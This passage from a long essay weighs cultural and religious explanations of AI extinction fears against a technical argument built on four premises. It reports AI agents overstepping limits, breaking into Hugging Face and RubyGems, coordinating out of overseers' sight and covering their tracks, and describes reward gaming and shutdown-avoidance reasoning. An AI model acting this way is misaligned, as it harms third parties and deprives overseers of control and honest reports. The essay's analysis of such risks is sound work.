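This could help an AI that is honest but unsure what to do. But in the misalignment scenario, the system hides its goal, so it wouldn't report the conflict that mattered most. The plan also seems inconsistent about who is in charge. The committee is supposed to give people the final say, but a superintelligent AI gets a vote equal to a human's when the contract comes up for revision. The reason given in the Chinese edition is that an AI would have no reason to obey mere commands, since humans would be far too weak to enforce them. However, an AI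 strong enough to ignore commands could presumably ignore a contract too.

Yang and his colleagues find a better argument in an old story from the *Han Feizi*. The physician Bian Que tells a ruler that he has a disease just under the skin, and the ruler says he is fine. Ten days later the disease has reached the flesh, and ten days after that the stomach, but the ruler still won't listen. At the next visit Bian Que sees him and runs away, because the disease has reached the marrow and can't be treated. Yang and his colleagues complain that the EU's categories ignore time, even though small risks grow. But they then match the marrow stage with risks that call for legal action. Since no treatment works at that stage, on their own analogy legal action would come too late.

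Unlike Zhao, they don't ask anyone to stop. They write that the ultimate purpose of setting the agenda for AI ethics is to make their country strong in science and technology. Yang also sees possible benefits. In *Superintelligence and the Resolution of Ontological Dilemmas* (2026), he suggests that superintelligence might help solve basic problems about existence. He criticizes scholars who dismiss superintelligence as a new kind of talk spread by industry and the media. He accepts that such talk can do harm, but thinks focusing on it misdirects the discussion.

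### Did they borrow the fear?

Someone who thinks existential fear of AI is Western could reply that these philosophers got it from the West, and their sources give this some support. Zhao's essay relies on Turing, Gödel and the idea of a technological singularity. Fudan's "ultraintelligent machine" is a phrase the British mathematician I. J. Good used in 1965, and Yang's four scientific responses are mostly familiar from debates in English. Yang and his colleagues draw on Hobbes, the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon, and Sloterdijk for their theory. Sloterdijk is the philosopher who said that Western reason had colonized the Eastern mind.

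The reasoning is less Western than the footnotes suggest, especially in Zhao's case. His argument depends on a conscious machine, which Bostrom's does not require. Zhao's AI also discards the values people gave it so that it can be free, whereas in the standard technical argument an AI protects the goal it already has. He would probably not have reversed two of the main steps if he had simply copied Bostrom. His reason for a ban comes from *shengsheng*, and his means of enforcing it comes from *tianxia*. Gan's fears for the family come from Confucian ethics. Yang and his colleagues come closest to borrowing outright, but they challenge the Western frameworks they discuss and cite Zhao as well as Bengio.

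None of these philosophers reached their conclusions in isolation from Western thought, so their agreement with Western pessimists is not independent confirmation. Chinese essays on AI ethics often cite Western philosophers, and after a century and a half of imported thought, it would be hard to find a Chinese philosopher of technology who had never encountered these ideas. But people can adopt an argument without sharing the religious upbringing of the person who first made it. Zhao uses the biblical creation story as a metaphor and treats the Christian inheritance as part of what makes AI dangerous.

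The claim that the fear is Western is therefore partly right as history, since much of the vocabulary and many of the best-known arguments began in the West. But it is wrong if it means that people need a Christian or human-centred outlook to take the danger seriously. Zhao is alarmed even though he blames the problem on people treating humanity as a god. His objection to losing human sovereignty is rather human-centred, but his rule against technologies that could end the species would apply even if humans had no special rank in nature. Song's link between the classics and calm also looks weaker, because Zhao and Gan work from some of the same traditions and reach the opposite conclusion.

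## The view that the danger is technical, whatever stories surround it

Zhao Tingyang would stop worrying about a machine that could never become aware of itself, but people who accept the technical case would not, because their argument doesn't depend on whether the machine has feelings or a mind. It also doesn't depend on the Book of Revelation or *Frankenstein*, so they can accept a cultural explanation of where the fear came from and still ask what is wrong with the argument.

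### Four premises

Philosophers have given the argument a fairly standard form. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, in *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey for the journal *Philosophy Compass*, ask why AI systems might seek power, how they could get it, why that might be catastrophic, and why anyone would deploy them. Their answers come down to roughly four premises:

1. AI systems may become more capable than people at tasks that bring power, such as planning, persuading and developing weapons.
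2. Training doesn't reliably give a system the goals its makers intend.
3. Most goals would give a capable system reasons to gain resources and to avoid being shut down.
4. Competition pushes companies and governments to deploy such systems before anyone knows whether they are safe.

If all four are true, somebody may deploy a system that takes power away from people permanently.

None of these premises involves consciousness, malice or rebellion. The one about capability concerns what a system can do, and Bales and colleagues say they don't assume AI will become conscious or have humanlike beliefs and desires. A system can have the wrong goal without wishing anyone harm, and it can resist being switched off because it couldn't then finish its task. The premise about competition is about people. So a theory of why people imagine an angry or newly conscious machine explains an idea that isn't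 part of the argument.

The argument doesn't need a single genius machine either. Software is easy to copy, so a very large number of merely competent systems could gain a lot of power by cooperating. People might also hand power over voluntarily, as an army would if it let AI control its drones. Swoboda and colleagues describe one AI that keeps improving its own intelligence, but that is only one way the capability premise could come true. They treat misuse, such as a terrorist using AI to design a pathogen, as a separate route to extinction that needs no misaligned system.

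The premise about training rests on how a common method, *reinforcement learning*, works. Designers let a system try a task, score the result, and adjust the system so that it scores better next time, without telling it how to do the task. After many rounds it may be very good at the task, but two things can go wrong.

The score used to train a system may reward the wrong behaviour. Designers who wanted a system to win a boat race in a video game rewarded it for collecting points, and it learned to steer in circles collecting them instead of winning. Or the score may be fine, and the system may still learn a goal that fits only the situations it met in training. In another experiment, researchers trained a system to collect virtual apples and avoid monsters. It learned to pick up shields, which helped against the monsters, and it went on collecting them where there were no monsters. Both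 systems competently pursued something their designers didn't want.

Philosophers call the premise about resources and shutdown *instrumental convergence*. Bales and colleagues illustrate it with an AI whose only goal is to prove mathematical theorems. Money would help this AI hire research assistants or pay for more computers. Money would also help with many other goals, though a system with the goal of doing nothing would have no use for it.

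Anthropic's strategy shows how competition affects a company that worries about safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reproduces a defence of the company by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Amodei wants to start a "race to the top", in which Anthropic shows that a company can build AI responsibly and others have to match it. He says this works far better if Anthropic is at the frontier. He may be right, but every company that reasons this way has a motive to keep up with the fastest. Companies can resist this pressure, though. According to Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing down reinforcement learning to improve safety after their models misbehaved.

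### Objections to the premises

Swoboda and colleagues complain that critics of existential risk get plenty of press coverage but seldom set out their arguments in academic work. Most of the academic objections that do exist target a particular premise.

Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon think that a machine would threaten humanity only if it were intelligent enough to reflect on its own goals, and that such a machine would look for ethical coherence, so it probably wouldn't keep pursuing an absurd goal. Similarly, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told *El País* in 2024 that she didn't believe a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values. Bales and colleagues answer that plenty of people in history have been able to reflect on their goals and have threatened large parts of humanity anyway. They can use human examples while insisting that AI needn't be humanlike,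 because they only need a counterexample to the idea that intelligence guarantees decent goals.

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, comes closer to a cultural reading. He suspects that instrumental convergence sounds plausible because people anthropomorphize machines and imagine what they would do in their place. He also points out that engineers don't pick goals at random, so the goals real systems will have matter much more than what most possible goals would lead to. Bales and colleagues largely accept this, and say that both sides should pay more attention to the goals future systems are likely to pursue.

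Others have examined the supposed subgoals one at a time. Dmitri Gallow found the case good for some and poor for others. Peter Salib argues that an AI would face the alignment problem too, and might avoid improving itself because it couldn't be sure of controlling its improved successor's goals. If Salib is right, an intelligence explosion is less likely, but a system would still have reasons to gather resources and stay switched on.

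Eric Drexler objects to an assumption behind both premises about goals. He thinks people can and should build very advanced AI that has no goals in the relevant sense. (Seymour's comparison of a language model to a thermostat is a blunter version of this view.) Joe Carlsmith replies that goals are useful for complicated work in the real world, so developers will either build them in or produce them by accident in training. Drexler may well be right that such AI is possible, but by the summer of 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were all running *agents*, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves.

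Steven Pinker and others object, more optimistically, that people design AI and can design it to be safe, and that a catastrophe would be bad for business. Swoboda and colleagues discuss a related argument, that there would be many "checkpoints for intervention" at which people could step in. How reassuring this is depends on whether developers notice bad behaviour in time.

Bales and colleagues advise readers to judge the argument as a case for plausibility, not as a proof, and they find little agreement about the odds. A few theorists think extinction is the default outcome, Carlsmith put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 above 10%, and others doubt that the risk deserves much attention.

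### What AI agents did in 2025 and 2026

In October 2025, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that the risk of the company's models contributing to a catastrophe by acting on their own was "very low, but not fully negligible". METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, agreed in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), partly because the models' abilities were limited.

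The evidence changed in July 2026, when OpenAI reported that some of its agents had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. According to Futrelle (2026), in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, outside investigators found a month later that about 1,200 agents had taken part. The agents had coordinated on message boards they set up without permission and tried to cover up what they did, although they left tens of thousands of messages behind. Futrelle notes that they didn't display superhuman intelligence.

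Meta then disclosed one break-in by its agents, and Anthropic eventually disclosed four. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), all four took place during security tests built by the same outside partner. Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but the tests were misconfigured and the connection was real. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts of its models' activity and found no other case as bad.

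The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access while measuring how well it could hack a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the test in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organizations.

OpenAI's list also grew in September. Futrelle reports that the company acknowledged first that its agents had hacked a German wiki, and then that they had attacked RubyGems, a store of code that much of the software industry relies on. According to the researchers who discovered the RubyGems attack, the agents tried to steal credentials and uploaded about 2,000 malicious packages. OpenAI called the agents' actions "benign". Security researchers also counted more than two dozen sites hit in attacks that OpenAI hadn't acknowledged by mid-September.

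Mitchell thinks these were failures of security rather than alignment, because OpenAI lacked proper security. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, reports her account of the Hugging Face break-in. She says OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that normally prevent hacking, and its engineers had accidentally left the model a route to the internet.

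Anthropic has given both answers about incidents involving its own models. According to a list of criticisms that Mowshowitz reproduces, it said in a letter to Congress, which it later walked back, that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration". But Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also attributes them to poor operational security and two alignment problems, which the company calls motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task.

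The two explanations are compatible. A bad configuration explains how an agent could reach a stranger's computer, but not why it broke in. Anthropic's phrase about a narrow task describes almost exactly what the premise about training predicts, and it doesn't mention hatred of humans or an awakening.

The incidents are weaker evidence for the premise about resources and shutdown. The attempt to cover up the Hugging Face break-in is roughly what the premise predicts, since discovery would probably have led people to stop the agents, but one case doesn't show a general tendency. Many of the other incidents happened in tests of hacking ability, with safeguards switched off. A system told to break into computers is more likely to break into the wrong one than a system doing bookkeeping.

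All this is a long way from extinction. Mitchell says OpenAI's staff could have switched the model off at any time. But Futrelle quotes Ajeya Cotra, who worked on the Hugging Face investigation, as saying that it felt more than halfway to a "full-blown AI takeover". Her estimate is hard to interpret because nobody can measure how close a takeover is. It is easier to assess her more specific worry that later groups of agents could hide their tracks better, so people might not get such a clear warning again.

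Mitchell's full remark also supports that worry, perhaps more than she intended. She says the operators had a chance to stop the model but missed it because they weren't paying attention.

Anthropic's very large search found only four break-ins, which sceptics can fairly cite. But the company's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed a set that contained one of the four, so a search that finds no break-ins may have left out the transcripts that contain them.

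### Why METR thought the risk was low

In August 2026 Anthropic published a 186-page risk report on its models as of July. A blog post reviewing it, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company had raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models' abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, and that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes.

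Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) responded for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They describe their review as fairly lightweight, since it relied only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or cut any part of the review, but cut nothing. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm was indeed low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

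METR has little reason to play down the danger, and researchers who share Coxon's fears have left AI companies to work there. People who fear an imminent catastrophe should therefore take seriously its judgment that the risk from existing models is low. But METR wasn't reassured about training. It was calm mainly because the premise about capability wasn't yet true, and AI companies are spending enormous sums to change that.

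They seem to be getting closer. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR again agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. In a companion assessment, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025.

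The philosopher David Thorstad challenges the expectation of runaway growth, arguing that hardware progress is slowing, that research becomes less productive as the easy discoveries run out, and that any path to better AI will eventually run into physical limits. Those limits could be a long way off, and METR's estimate is evidence that the slowdown hadn't arrived by late 2026. Thorstad can still reply that one burst of acceleration doesn't show that growth will continue until machines are as far above people as people are above mice. This disagreement is about AI and would be the same without any apocalyptic stories.

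Cotra thinks there is no settled way to measure whether AI systems might try to escape human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has only taught the models to do well on those tests. A sceptic could therefore say that nobody has shown a serious danger, though there is also no proof that more powerful versions of these systems would be safe.

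### Bareis and colleagues on the academic literature

A review of published research looks much worse for the pessimists. In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) examined what scholars assume when they write about existential risk from AI. On 27 September 2024 they searched the academic databases Scopus and Web of Science for papers that combined AI with phrases such as "existential risk", "human extinction" or "rogue AI". The search returned 233 results, of which 81 remained after they removed duplicates and papers that barely discussed the subject. At least two of the three researchers read each paper and recorded how it defined AI, how it treated timing and probability, and what it said about economic and political conditions.

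Many of the papers defined AI by its competition with humans. A considerable share connected loss of control with consciousness, sentience or self-awareness, and often assumed, without explaining how, that machines would acquire these. One predicted that AI would develop motivations as it became aware of its "own mortality". Probability estimates were also common. One paper put the chance of AGI within the next few years at 5%, and another concluded that AI would permanently disempower humanity by 2100 at the latest. Bareis and colleagues think such figures falsely appear precise and make authors look like experts on the future. Almost none of the papers discussed chips, investment, or who owns the infrastructure.

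Much of this criticism of the papers is convincing. Anyone who argues that AI will be dangerous because it will become conscious should give a reason to think it will become conscious. The same criticism applies to Zhao and Gan. But Bareis and colleagues use words like "many" and "considerable" instead of counting how many of the 81 papers rely on consciousness, so readers can't tell whether a fifth of them do or more than half.

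Their sample also probably lacks the work on which the technical case now rests. They searched before the incidents of 2026. Their search terms picked out papers that mention extinction, which a paper about an experiment on a boat that goes in circles need not do. They cite none of the experiments on training that Bales and colleagues rely on, though they do quote a philosophy paper that names the problems. Companies and evaluators such as METR also publish most of their findings on their own websites, which neither database is designed to cover.

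They chose peer-reviewed work because they expected it to be more rigorous, but they concede that many critics of existential risk seem to publish elsewhere. Many of its proponents do too. The sample includes Thorstad's critique and a paper on actual cases of misalignment, so it covers some of the technical debate. But it is better evidence of how academics wrote about AI catastrophe up to 2024 than of whether the four premises are true.

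One could fairly object that a company's report on its own models is a poor substitute for peer review, and this is a good reason to want more independent tests like the British one. But the objection doesn't justify judging the technical case by papers that assume sentience, because the technical case doesn't depend on that assumption.

Bareis and colleagues extend this kind of reading to the name of a difficult test of academic knowledge, which AI researchers call "Humanity's Last Exam". They see a threat in the name, as if people will have lost something once a machine passes. The name does sound ominous, but it doesn't affect a machine's score, which depends on how many questions the machine answers correctly. Their warning against inferring general ability from success on tests is better founded.

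### Ball's case against the industry

Ball, writing in *Prospect* in October 2026, blames the extinction story on the AI industry. He says Silicon Valley has promoted the myth of the lone genius so well that it now seems to believe it. By the logic of that myth, if AI is the product of special genius, it must be specially dangerous. He adds that people assume nobody can stop technical progress because they treat it almost as a law of nature. Seymour, writing in *Jacobin*, is harsher about the commercial side, arguing that a machine that could destroy everyone also seems worth a massive share of society's resources.

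Ball wrote in September that Coxon and Hubinger both seemed sincere, but he complained that journalists hadn't asked how Hubinger arrived at his figure of more than 10%, which looked to him "plucked out of thin air". The complaint is fair, and Cotra, who is far more worried than Ball, also says that there are no settled methods for measuring this risk. But a figure without a derivation could as easily be too low as too high.

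The industry clearly spread the story, but it didn't invent it. Ball himself mentions Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Stephen Hawking's warnings, and neither man had an AI product to sell. Wiener and Samuel Butler raised similar worries long before there was an AI industry. Some of the newer evidence also comes from outside the companies: a government institute caught Mythos 5 going beyond its test. Telling customers that a product hacks strangers would also be a strange way to sell it, although Seymour might say that even this advertises its power.

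Ball's criticism of language is more useful. He quotes the linguist Brigitte Nerlich, who noticed that the independent report on the OpenAI break-in described the agents like employees, using words such as "coordinators" and "recruiters", but didn't treat the company as being in charge. Headlines saying a model had "gone rogue" likewise shifted the blame from OpenAI to its software. People who hear the story this way may forget to ask who left the connection open.

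But plainer words don't change what happened. Many copies of a program exchanged messages and got into another company's computers, and the people responsible for the program didn't notice in time. This description makes OpenAI look worse, and the episode is no less worrying. Ball thinks the real dangers of AI, such as fraud and deepfakes, urgently need legislation. Many people who fear extinction also want laws that hold AI companies responsible for what their systems do.

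### Which premises a cultural reading could weaken

A cultural reading is most useful against the premise about competition, because that premise is about how people behave. If executives race partly because they believe that progress is inevitable, or that only they can be trusted with it, then historians and sociologists can show that these beliefs are mistaken. Companies and governments that stopped believing them might slow down. The cultural reading would then have reduced the danger by changing people's behaviour, without showing that the danger had been imaginary.

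Goertzel may be right that people find the premise about resources and shutdown plausible because they imagine themselves in the machine's position. That possibility is a good reason to restate the premise without any human feelings and see whether it still makes sense. It does for an AI that proves theorems, since more computers would let it prove more theorems whether or not it enjoys having them. Experiments are needed to find out how strongly real systems behave this way.

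A cultural reading can affect how much weight people give to forecasts of AI capability. If insiders are prone to exaggerate the importance of their own work, their predictions of superintelligence should get less weight, and so should their probabilities of doom. This reasoning doesn't apply to outsiders' measurements, such as METR's estimate of how fast the models are improving. Thorstad's arguments about hardware and research productivity would be a better reason to doubt that the improvement will last.

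Cultural and religious readings of AI fears hardly weaken the premise about training, because nobody's religious upbringing affects whether a system rewarded for points will finish the race. To weaken it, critics would need evidence that AI systems keep their makers' intended goals even in situations that neither training nor testing covered, and METR doesn't think Anthropic has produced that evidence yet.

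## Does the origin of a fear count against it?

The German philosopher Karl Löwith, who had fled Nazi Germany, argued in *Meaning in History* (1949) that the modern belief in progress was Christian eschatology with God removed, and he thought this discredited the belief. Claims of this form are known as the *secularisation thesis*. Critics who call AI doom a secular religion have since said much the same about fear of AI. The philosophers who answered Löwith worked out much of what can be said today about whether that fear has religious origins and whether such origins count against it.

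### Löwith and Blumenberg on progress

According to Löwith, Greeks and Romans thought of history as a cycle in which cities and peoples grow, mature and decline as plants do. Jews and Christians replaced the cycle with a single story that has a beginning and an end, and they lived in expectation of that end. Voltaire, Hegel and Marx stopped expecting a Last Judgement but still treated history as one story moving toward fulfilment. Löwith concluded that modern people still rely on the hope of fulfilment after giving up the religious faith that was its only justification.

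The best-known reply came from Hans Blumenberg in *The Legitimacy of the Modern Age* (1983; first published in German in 1966). "Secularization" was also the word for a state's seizure of church property, and Blumenberg treats Löwith's thesis as an accusation of theft. An accuser would have to identify the stolen property and show that the church originally owned it and that somebody took it.

Blumenberg thinks the case for tracing the idea of progress to Christian teaching about the end of the world fails. In that teaching, the end breaks into history from outside, whereas progress grows out of what people are already doing. Progress is also a hopeful idea, but the early church soon began to pray for the end to be postponed, and by the time the idea of progress appeared, Christians regarded the end with more dread than hope. Blumenberg finds likelier sources in astronomy, where measurements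 improved over many generations, and in literature, where writers stopped assuming that nobody could equal the ancients.

Blumenberg still thinks Christianity influenced the modern idea of progress. Christianity had claimed to explain the whole of history, from Creation to the Last Judgement. People who no longer accepted that explanation felt they still needed one, so they stretched a modest idea, that knowledge can improve, into a law that history as a whole must improve. He calls this *reoccupation*, because modern people kept religion's question and put their own answer in place of the old one. One can reject the law and still accept that knowledge can improve.

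Scholars still disagree about the genealogical method. *Secularization, Genealogy, and the Legitimacy of the Modern Age* (2019) examines what a genealogy of the secular world can accomplish and how to build on Blumenberg without repeating his errors.

### Moynihan on omnipotence and extinction

In *Untangling Religion From Our AI Debates*, the historian of ideas Thomas Moynihan applies Blumenberg's argument to AI. Moynihan, a visiting researcher at a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, takes the danger seriously. He also thinks the religious echoes are real, and he finds a more interesting one than the usual comparison with the Book of Revelation.

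Some medieval thinkers held that the world has a rational order, with a reason for everything. Muslim theologians of the Ashʿarite school objected that this limited God, who could have made things otherwise. Christians such as William of Ockham later took the objection further. They distinguished God's absolute power, which covers everything he could do, from his "ordered" power, which covers what he does while respecting morality and the laws of nature. Nobody could predict or govern a God considered only in terms of his absolute power. Moynihan compares absolute power to an unaligned superintelligence and ordered power to an aligned one.

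This parallel is closer than most, because both worries are about an agent whose power doesn't guarantee its goodwill, and neither requires the agent to be malicious. But the theologians believed that God had bound himself to behave well. Nobody can assume that about an AI, which is why people work on alignment. The resemblance may also have a simpler cause than inheritance, since anyone who thinks carefully about an enormously powerful agent will probably ask whether it has to be good, even without knowing the theology.

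Blumenberg had already given the medieval doctrine a large part in his history. He thought it destroyed people's trust in the order of the world, and that modern science began as their response. They could no longer count on the world being arranged for their benefit, so they set out to build what security they could "even if there is no God". If he is right, a frightening theological idea led people to do something useful.

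Moynihan also distinguishes apocalypse from extinction, the subject of his 2020 book. An apocalypse completes the moral order of the universe, since good and evil finally get what they deserve. Extinction ends that order, because the creatures who cared about good and evil disappear while a universe that never shared their values carries on. Extinction, he writes, "heralds only the ending of sense". He thinks the idea of extinction is distinctly modern, because people could hardly form it while they believed the universe was on the side of goodness.

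Moynihan thinks the old expectations distort how people talk about extinction, though he doesn't think the fear of it is just the old fear under a new name. For example, some people who worry about AI seem to believe that an aligned superintelligence would settle every important question for good, and that humanity should then lock in the answers and spread them through the universe. He sees in this the Christian hope for a final, perfect state, which can tempt people to act rashly because so much seems to depend on the next few years. He would rather aim to keep the world survivable than to solve it. He admits that he may have overreached in the same way at the end of his own book.

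Moynihan's conclusion follows Blumenberg's treatment of progress. He separates the modest claim that a capable AI with the wrong goal could kill everyone from the stretched claim that history is about to end in either paradise or extinction. A person can reject the second and still have to deal with the first. Moynihan thinks the danger is itself a reason to watch for distortion, since people who face a real risk need to describe it accurately.

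### Bulverism, and when debunking works

The *genetic fallacy* is judging a claim true or false by where it came from. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of the ring structure of benzene after dreaming of a snake that seized its own tail. A dream is a poor source of chemistry, but experiments have shown that benzene does have a ring structure.

In an essay of the 1940s, the novelist and Christian apologist C. S. Lewis named a related habit *Bulverism*, after an imaginary boy called Ezekiel Bulver. Ezekiel hears his father argue that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third, and his mother reply, "Oh you say that because you are a man." He realizes that he never needs to refute anybody again, because he can assume his opponents are wrong and explain how they came to be so silly. Lewis was complaining about followers of Freud and Marx, who explained religious belief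 away. It is a little odd that his defence of believers now helps people accused of having a religion.

Lewis also gave an example of what to do instead. Suppose a man says he has a large balance at the bank, and you suspect wishful thinking. You can find out only by going through his accounts, not by studying his character. It's worth asking why he got the sum wrong only if you find that he did.

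Most people can't check the arguments about AI themselves and have to rely on witnesses like Coxon and Hubinger, so asking about a witness's psychology isn't Bulverism, C. S. Lewis's term for assuming a view is wrong and then explaining why someone holds it.

A *debunking argument* is the respectable version of the habit. The philosopher Guy Kahane gave it a standard form in 2011:

1. A certain process explains why someone holds a belief.
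2. That process is "off track", meaning that it doesn't respond to whether the belief is true.
3. So the belief is unjustified, unless the person has other grounds for it.

A smoke alarm wired to a timer shows how a fear's origin affects its value as evidence. The alarm rings at eight every morning whether or not there is a fire. Once you know about the timer, the ringing gives you no reason to leave the house. It also gives you no reason to think the house is safe, and smelling smoke is still a good reason to leave.

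To debunk fear of AI, a critic therefore has to do more than point out a resemblance. The critic needs evidence that culture produces the fear, and the direct evidence on films and on fear of death is thin. The critic also has to show that culture would produce the fear whether or not AI was dangerous. Some stories do pass on accurate warnings. On the Indonesian island of Simeulue, families passed down songs and tales about a tsunami in 1907, with the advice to run for the hills after a strong earthquake. When the tsunami of 2004 came, nearly everyone there survived. Those stories were based on a real tsunami, however, while tales about golems and wishes aren't based on experience of a superintelligence, though they may contain some wisdom about literal-minded servants.

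Even then, the argument works only against people who have no other grounds for their fear. It could work well against someone who fears AI because of *The Terminator* and has never heard an argument about how AI is trained, but it is much weaker against a researcher who has watched a model break out of a test.

Amia Srinivasan, a philosopher at Oxford, has examined how such arguments can prove too much. Nearly everyone, including the people who write genealogies, would hold different opinions if they had grown up somewhere else. If an accidental origin were enough to discredit a belief, it would discredit their beliefs too. She also thinks that genealogies can show what a way of thinking does in the world. Dong's article on who benefits from the phrase "existential risk" is best read this way, and it can be right about the politics without settling whether the risk exists.

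### How much a successful debunking would change

An example with invented numbers shows what a debunking argument can achieve when it succeeds completely. Suppose someone initially thinks there is a 10% chance that a new technology is very dangerous. Experts raise the alarm 90% of the time when a danger is real and 30% of the time when it isn't, and they now raise the alarm about this technology.

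The table covers 1,000 hypothetical technologies like it, of which 100 are dangerous and 900 are harmless. In the first row, the experts are as good as that. In the middle row, culture raises their rate of false alarms to 60%. In the last row, a culture obsessed with doom makes them raise the alarm 90% of the time, whether or not the technology is dangerous.

| What drives the alarm | Alarms about dangerous technologies | Alarms about harmless ones | Chance of danger, given an alarm |
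|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly the danger | 90 | 270 | 90 in 360, or 25% |
| Danger and culture | 90 | 540 | 90 in 630, or 14% |
| Culture alone | 90 | 810 | 90 in 900, or 10% |

The alarm at first raises the probability from 10% to 25%. If the person later learns that culture would have produced the alarm whether or not there was danger, the alarm becomes uninformative, like the one on the timer, and the probability returns to 10% rather than falling to zero. To lower it further, a critic would have to show that experts are *more* likely to raise the alarm when there is no danger than when there is, and critics who offer cultural readings rarely try to show this.

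The same calculation is shorter in odds. A probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. To account for evidence, one multiplies the odds by how many times likelier the evidence is if the danger is real than if it is not. The experts' alarm is three times likelier (90% against 30%), so the odds become 3 to 9, or 25%. Under the cultural explanation, the alarm is equally likely either way, so one multiplies by 1 and the probability stays at 10%.

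Now add a second piece of evidence, such as a laboratory test whose result is four times likelier if the technology is dangerous. Starting from 10%, the test alone gives odds of 4 to 9, or about 31%. With the experts' alarm as well, the odds would be 12 to 9, or about 57%. Debunking the alarm is therefore worth a good deal, since it takes the estimate from 57% down to 31%. But it leaves the test exactly as informative as before. (This assumes that the experts weren't alarmed *because* of the test. If they were, counting both would count the same evidence twice.)

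A critic might object that culture also produced the 10% the person started with. That could well be true, and there is no agreed method for choosing such a starting point. But debunking the 10% wouldn't justify replacing it with zero. It would leave the person without a number, and they would have to study AI to find a better one.

### The argument from failed prophecies

Someone who can't judge the technical arguments may look for a shortcut. The web developer Maciej Cegłowski offered one at a conference in Zagreb in October 2016, and the text of his talk, Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), is still popular. He distinguishes an inside view of an argument, based on its merits, from an outside view, based on who is making it and how. He gives the example of visitors in robes and beads who tell you that a UFO is coming in two years. After an hour you can't fault their reasoning, but they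 live in a remote compound and speak in unison, and you conclude from all your experience that they are a cult.

Cegłowski argues from the inside by finding fault with several premises. He doubts, for instance, that intelligence is a single quantity that a machine could keep increasing. He also argues from the outside, calling belief in superintelligence "Religion 2.0". In his description, the AI is all-powerful, all-knowing, and either benevolent or a devil, and believers feel they must act now and need money. He counts four ways in which it offers them immortality.

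The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, replied a few months later. Its *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017) separates his inside arguments from his wider concerns. This is a sensible way to read him, because the inside arguments would count against superintelligence even if its believers were ordinary people.

The outside view is a reasonable first filter. Nobody has time to refute every stranger at the door, and Cegłowski admits that he is easily persuaded. He credits the idea of distrusting one's own judgement in this way to an essay by Scott Alexander, who nevertheless takes the danger from AI seriously. But the filter judges an argument by how the people making it come across. A group of dull people in suits rather than robes could pass it with the same argument about AI, even though the argument would be no better.

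Cegłowski's opening example also weakens his argument. In 1945, physicists preparing the first atomic bomb test wondered whether it might set the atmosphere on fire, since two nitrogen nuclei can fuse and release energy. From the outside, this would have sounded like another prophecy of doom by fire. The physicists took the inside view and calculated the risk, finding a satisfactory margin of safety. Cegłowski says they could trust the calculation because they understood nuclear reactions fairly well, and he compares the present understanding of minds to seventeenth-century alchemy. If that is right, nobody can do the equivalent calculation for superintelligence, and this gives little reason to feel safe.

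The talk is out of date in one important respect. Cegłowski called AI risk "string theory for computer programmers", because it was "completely inaccessible to experiment given our current technology". In June 2026, Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* recommended the talk again and quoted this line without the words "given our current technology". By then researchers had been running experiments on badly specified goals for years, and a month later OpenAI reported the break-in at Hugging Face.

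Unlike Cegłowski, who argues from resemblance to a cult, other sceptics discuss how past prophecies turned out. They say everyone who has predicted the end of the world by a date now past was wrong, so a new prediction deserves belief only if something sets it apart. Climate science passes this test, because 17 climate models published between 1970 and 2000 all correctly projected warming, and 10 got its rate about right. AI research has a worse record. In a 1973 British report, James Lighthill found that the field's researchers were disappointed with 25 years of work, and in 1992 Japan's Fifth Generation computer project ended quietly after the government had spent about $850 million.

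It is fair to ask what sets a prediction apart from earlier ones that failed, but the AI examples weren't predictions of catastrophe. Researchers in the 1960s promised useful machines too soon, which is a good reason to distrust their timetables. More recently, AI has often passed tests earlier than forecasters expected.

Much also depends on the comparison class, the group of past cases with which a new case is compared. Coxon's warning belongs both with the 200-odd failed dates for the apocalypse on the list that Thelot cites and with engineers' warnings about machines they had worked on. For example, the night before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, engineers at the company that made its booster rockets argued against launching in such cold weather. Engineers' warnings are sometimes right and sometimes wrong. The choice between the two classes decides the answer, and making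 that choice requires the inside view again, because one has to ask what Coxon's reasons were.

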